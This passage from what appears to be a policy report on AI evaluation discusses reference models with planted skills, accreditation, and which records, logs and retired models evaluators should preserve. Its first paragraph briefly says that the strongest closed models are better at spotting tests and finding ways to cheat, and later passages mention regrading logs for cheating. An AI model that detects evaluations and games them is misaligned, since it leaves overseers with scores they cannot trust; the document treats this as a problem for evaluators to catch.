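It's also hard to know how well a planted skill represents a natural one. Training might make the skill unusually easy to bring out, or hide it in a way that natural skills are never hidden. Any model an organiser could safely send to a dozen laboratories would probably also be weaker than the best closed models, which are better at spotting tests and finding ways to cheat. A laboratory that failed would clearly have something to fix, but one that passed would have shown only basic competence and could still badly underestimate the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

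Formal accreditation looks further off, at least for tests of agents. An accreditation body has to judge whether a method is valid, which is hard while evaluators still change their methods with each generation of models. Kalkar and colleagues describe accreditation bodies for AI evaluation as nascent. Accreditation might be feasible sooner for simple question sets, since laboratories already get similar results on them.

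Reference models need much less from governments. An organiser would need a few permanent specialists, computing power and enough secure funding to run a new round every few months. It wouldn't need legal powers, because it would own its reference models and participation would be voluntary. A regulator or a large customer could give laboratories a reason to join by asking to see their scores.

### What evaluators have to keep

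If a laboratory keeps only the final score, others cannot build on its work, however good it is. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a verification record should cover the exact version of the system, its components, the external tools that affected the result and the safeguards within the scope of the review, and should list what the evaluator left out. Evaluators need to keep more than this for later comparisons.

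| What to keep | Why a later team would need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and who hosted it | To avoid comparing two models that share a name |
| The harness, prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts | To repeat the test or see what has changed |
| Full logs of each attempt | To look for cheating, faults and grading errors |
| Old test sets and environments, including their known faults | To run new models on the old test |
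| Access to retired models | To run old models on the new test |

The OECD's laboratory rules count a study's original records as raw data, which can include recordings from automated instruments. The closest equivalent in AI is a full log like those Inspect produces. Logs can partly make up for losing access to a model, because evaluators who change their minds about what counts as cheating can regrade old attempts without running the model again. But a log can't show what the old model would have done with a better harness or ten times as many tokens.

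Access to retired models matters most when a test changes. When MLE-bench gave models more time, GPT-4o's score rose, but the standard error of the difference was about 13 points, too large to show much about how far the extra time helped. Running ten old models on both versions with similar precision would have cut the standard error of the average difference to about 4 points (13 divided by the square root of 10). That would have been enough to judge roughly how a score on one version translates into a score on the other.

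This works best if the change affects all models about equally. It often won't, so evaluators would want to keep old models of varying strength from several developers.

Laboratories can preserve open-weight models themselves by storing the weights and the software that runs them. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could serve as reference points for comparison for many years. Closed models are harder to preserve because only the developer has the weights, and outsiders lose access when it stops offering the model. A developer could keep a retired model and reopen it to evaluators from time to time, including the version without safeguards if the original test used one. This would take some computing power and staff time, but it would reveal much less about the developer's current technology than access to a new model does.

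Old test environments can be awkward to keep. If AISI repairs the faulty router in Zero Energy, it will need a copy of the faulty network to compare new models with GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions. Some old set-ups, such as AISI's cyber tests with open internet access, are no longer safe to run unchanged. An evaluator would have to run the old test with newer protections, and rerun some old models the same way to check whether the protections had changed the scores.

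Evaluation records also need secure storage, because logs from a biological test may contain the dangerous answers the test was designed to elicit, and logs from a cyber test may contain working attacks. A public archive could hold the settings and scores, but the rest would need controlled access for as long as anyone might want to compare results. A private evaluator that lost its funding would need somewhere to send its records, and few organisations could securely store instructions for making a weapon.
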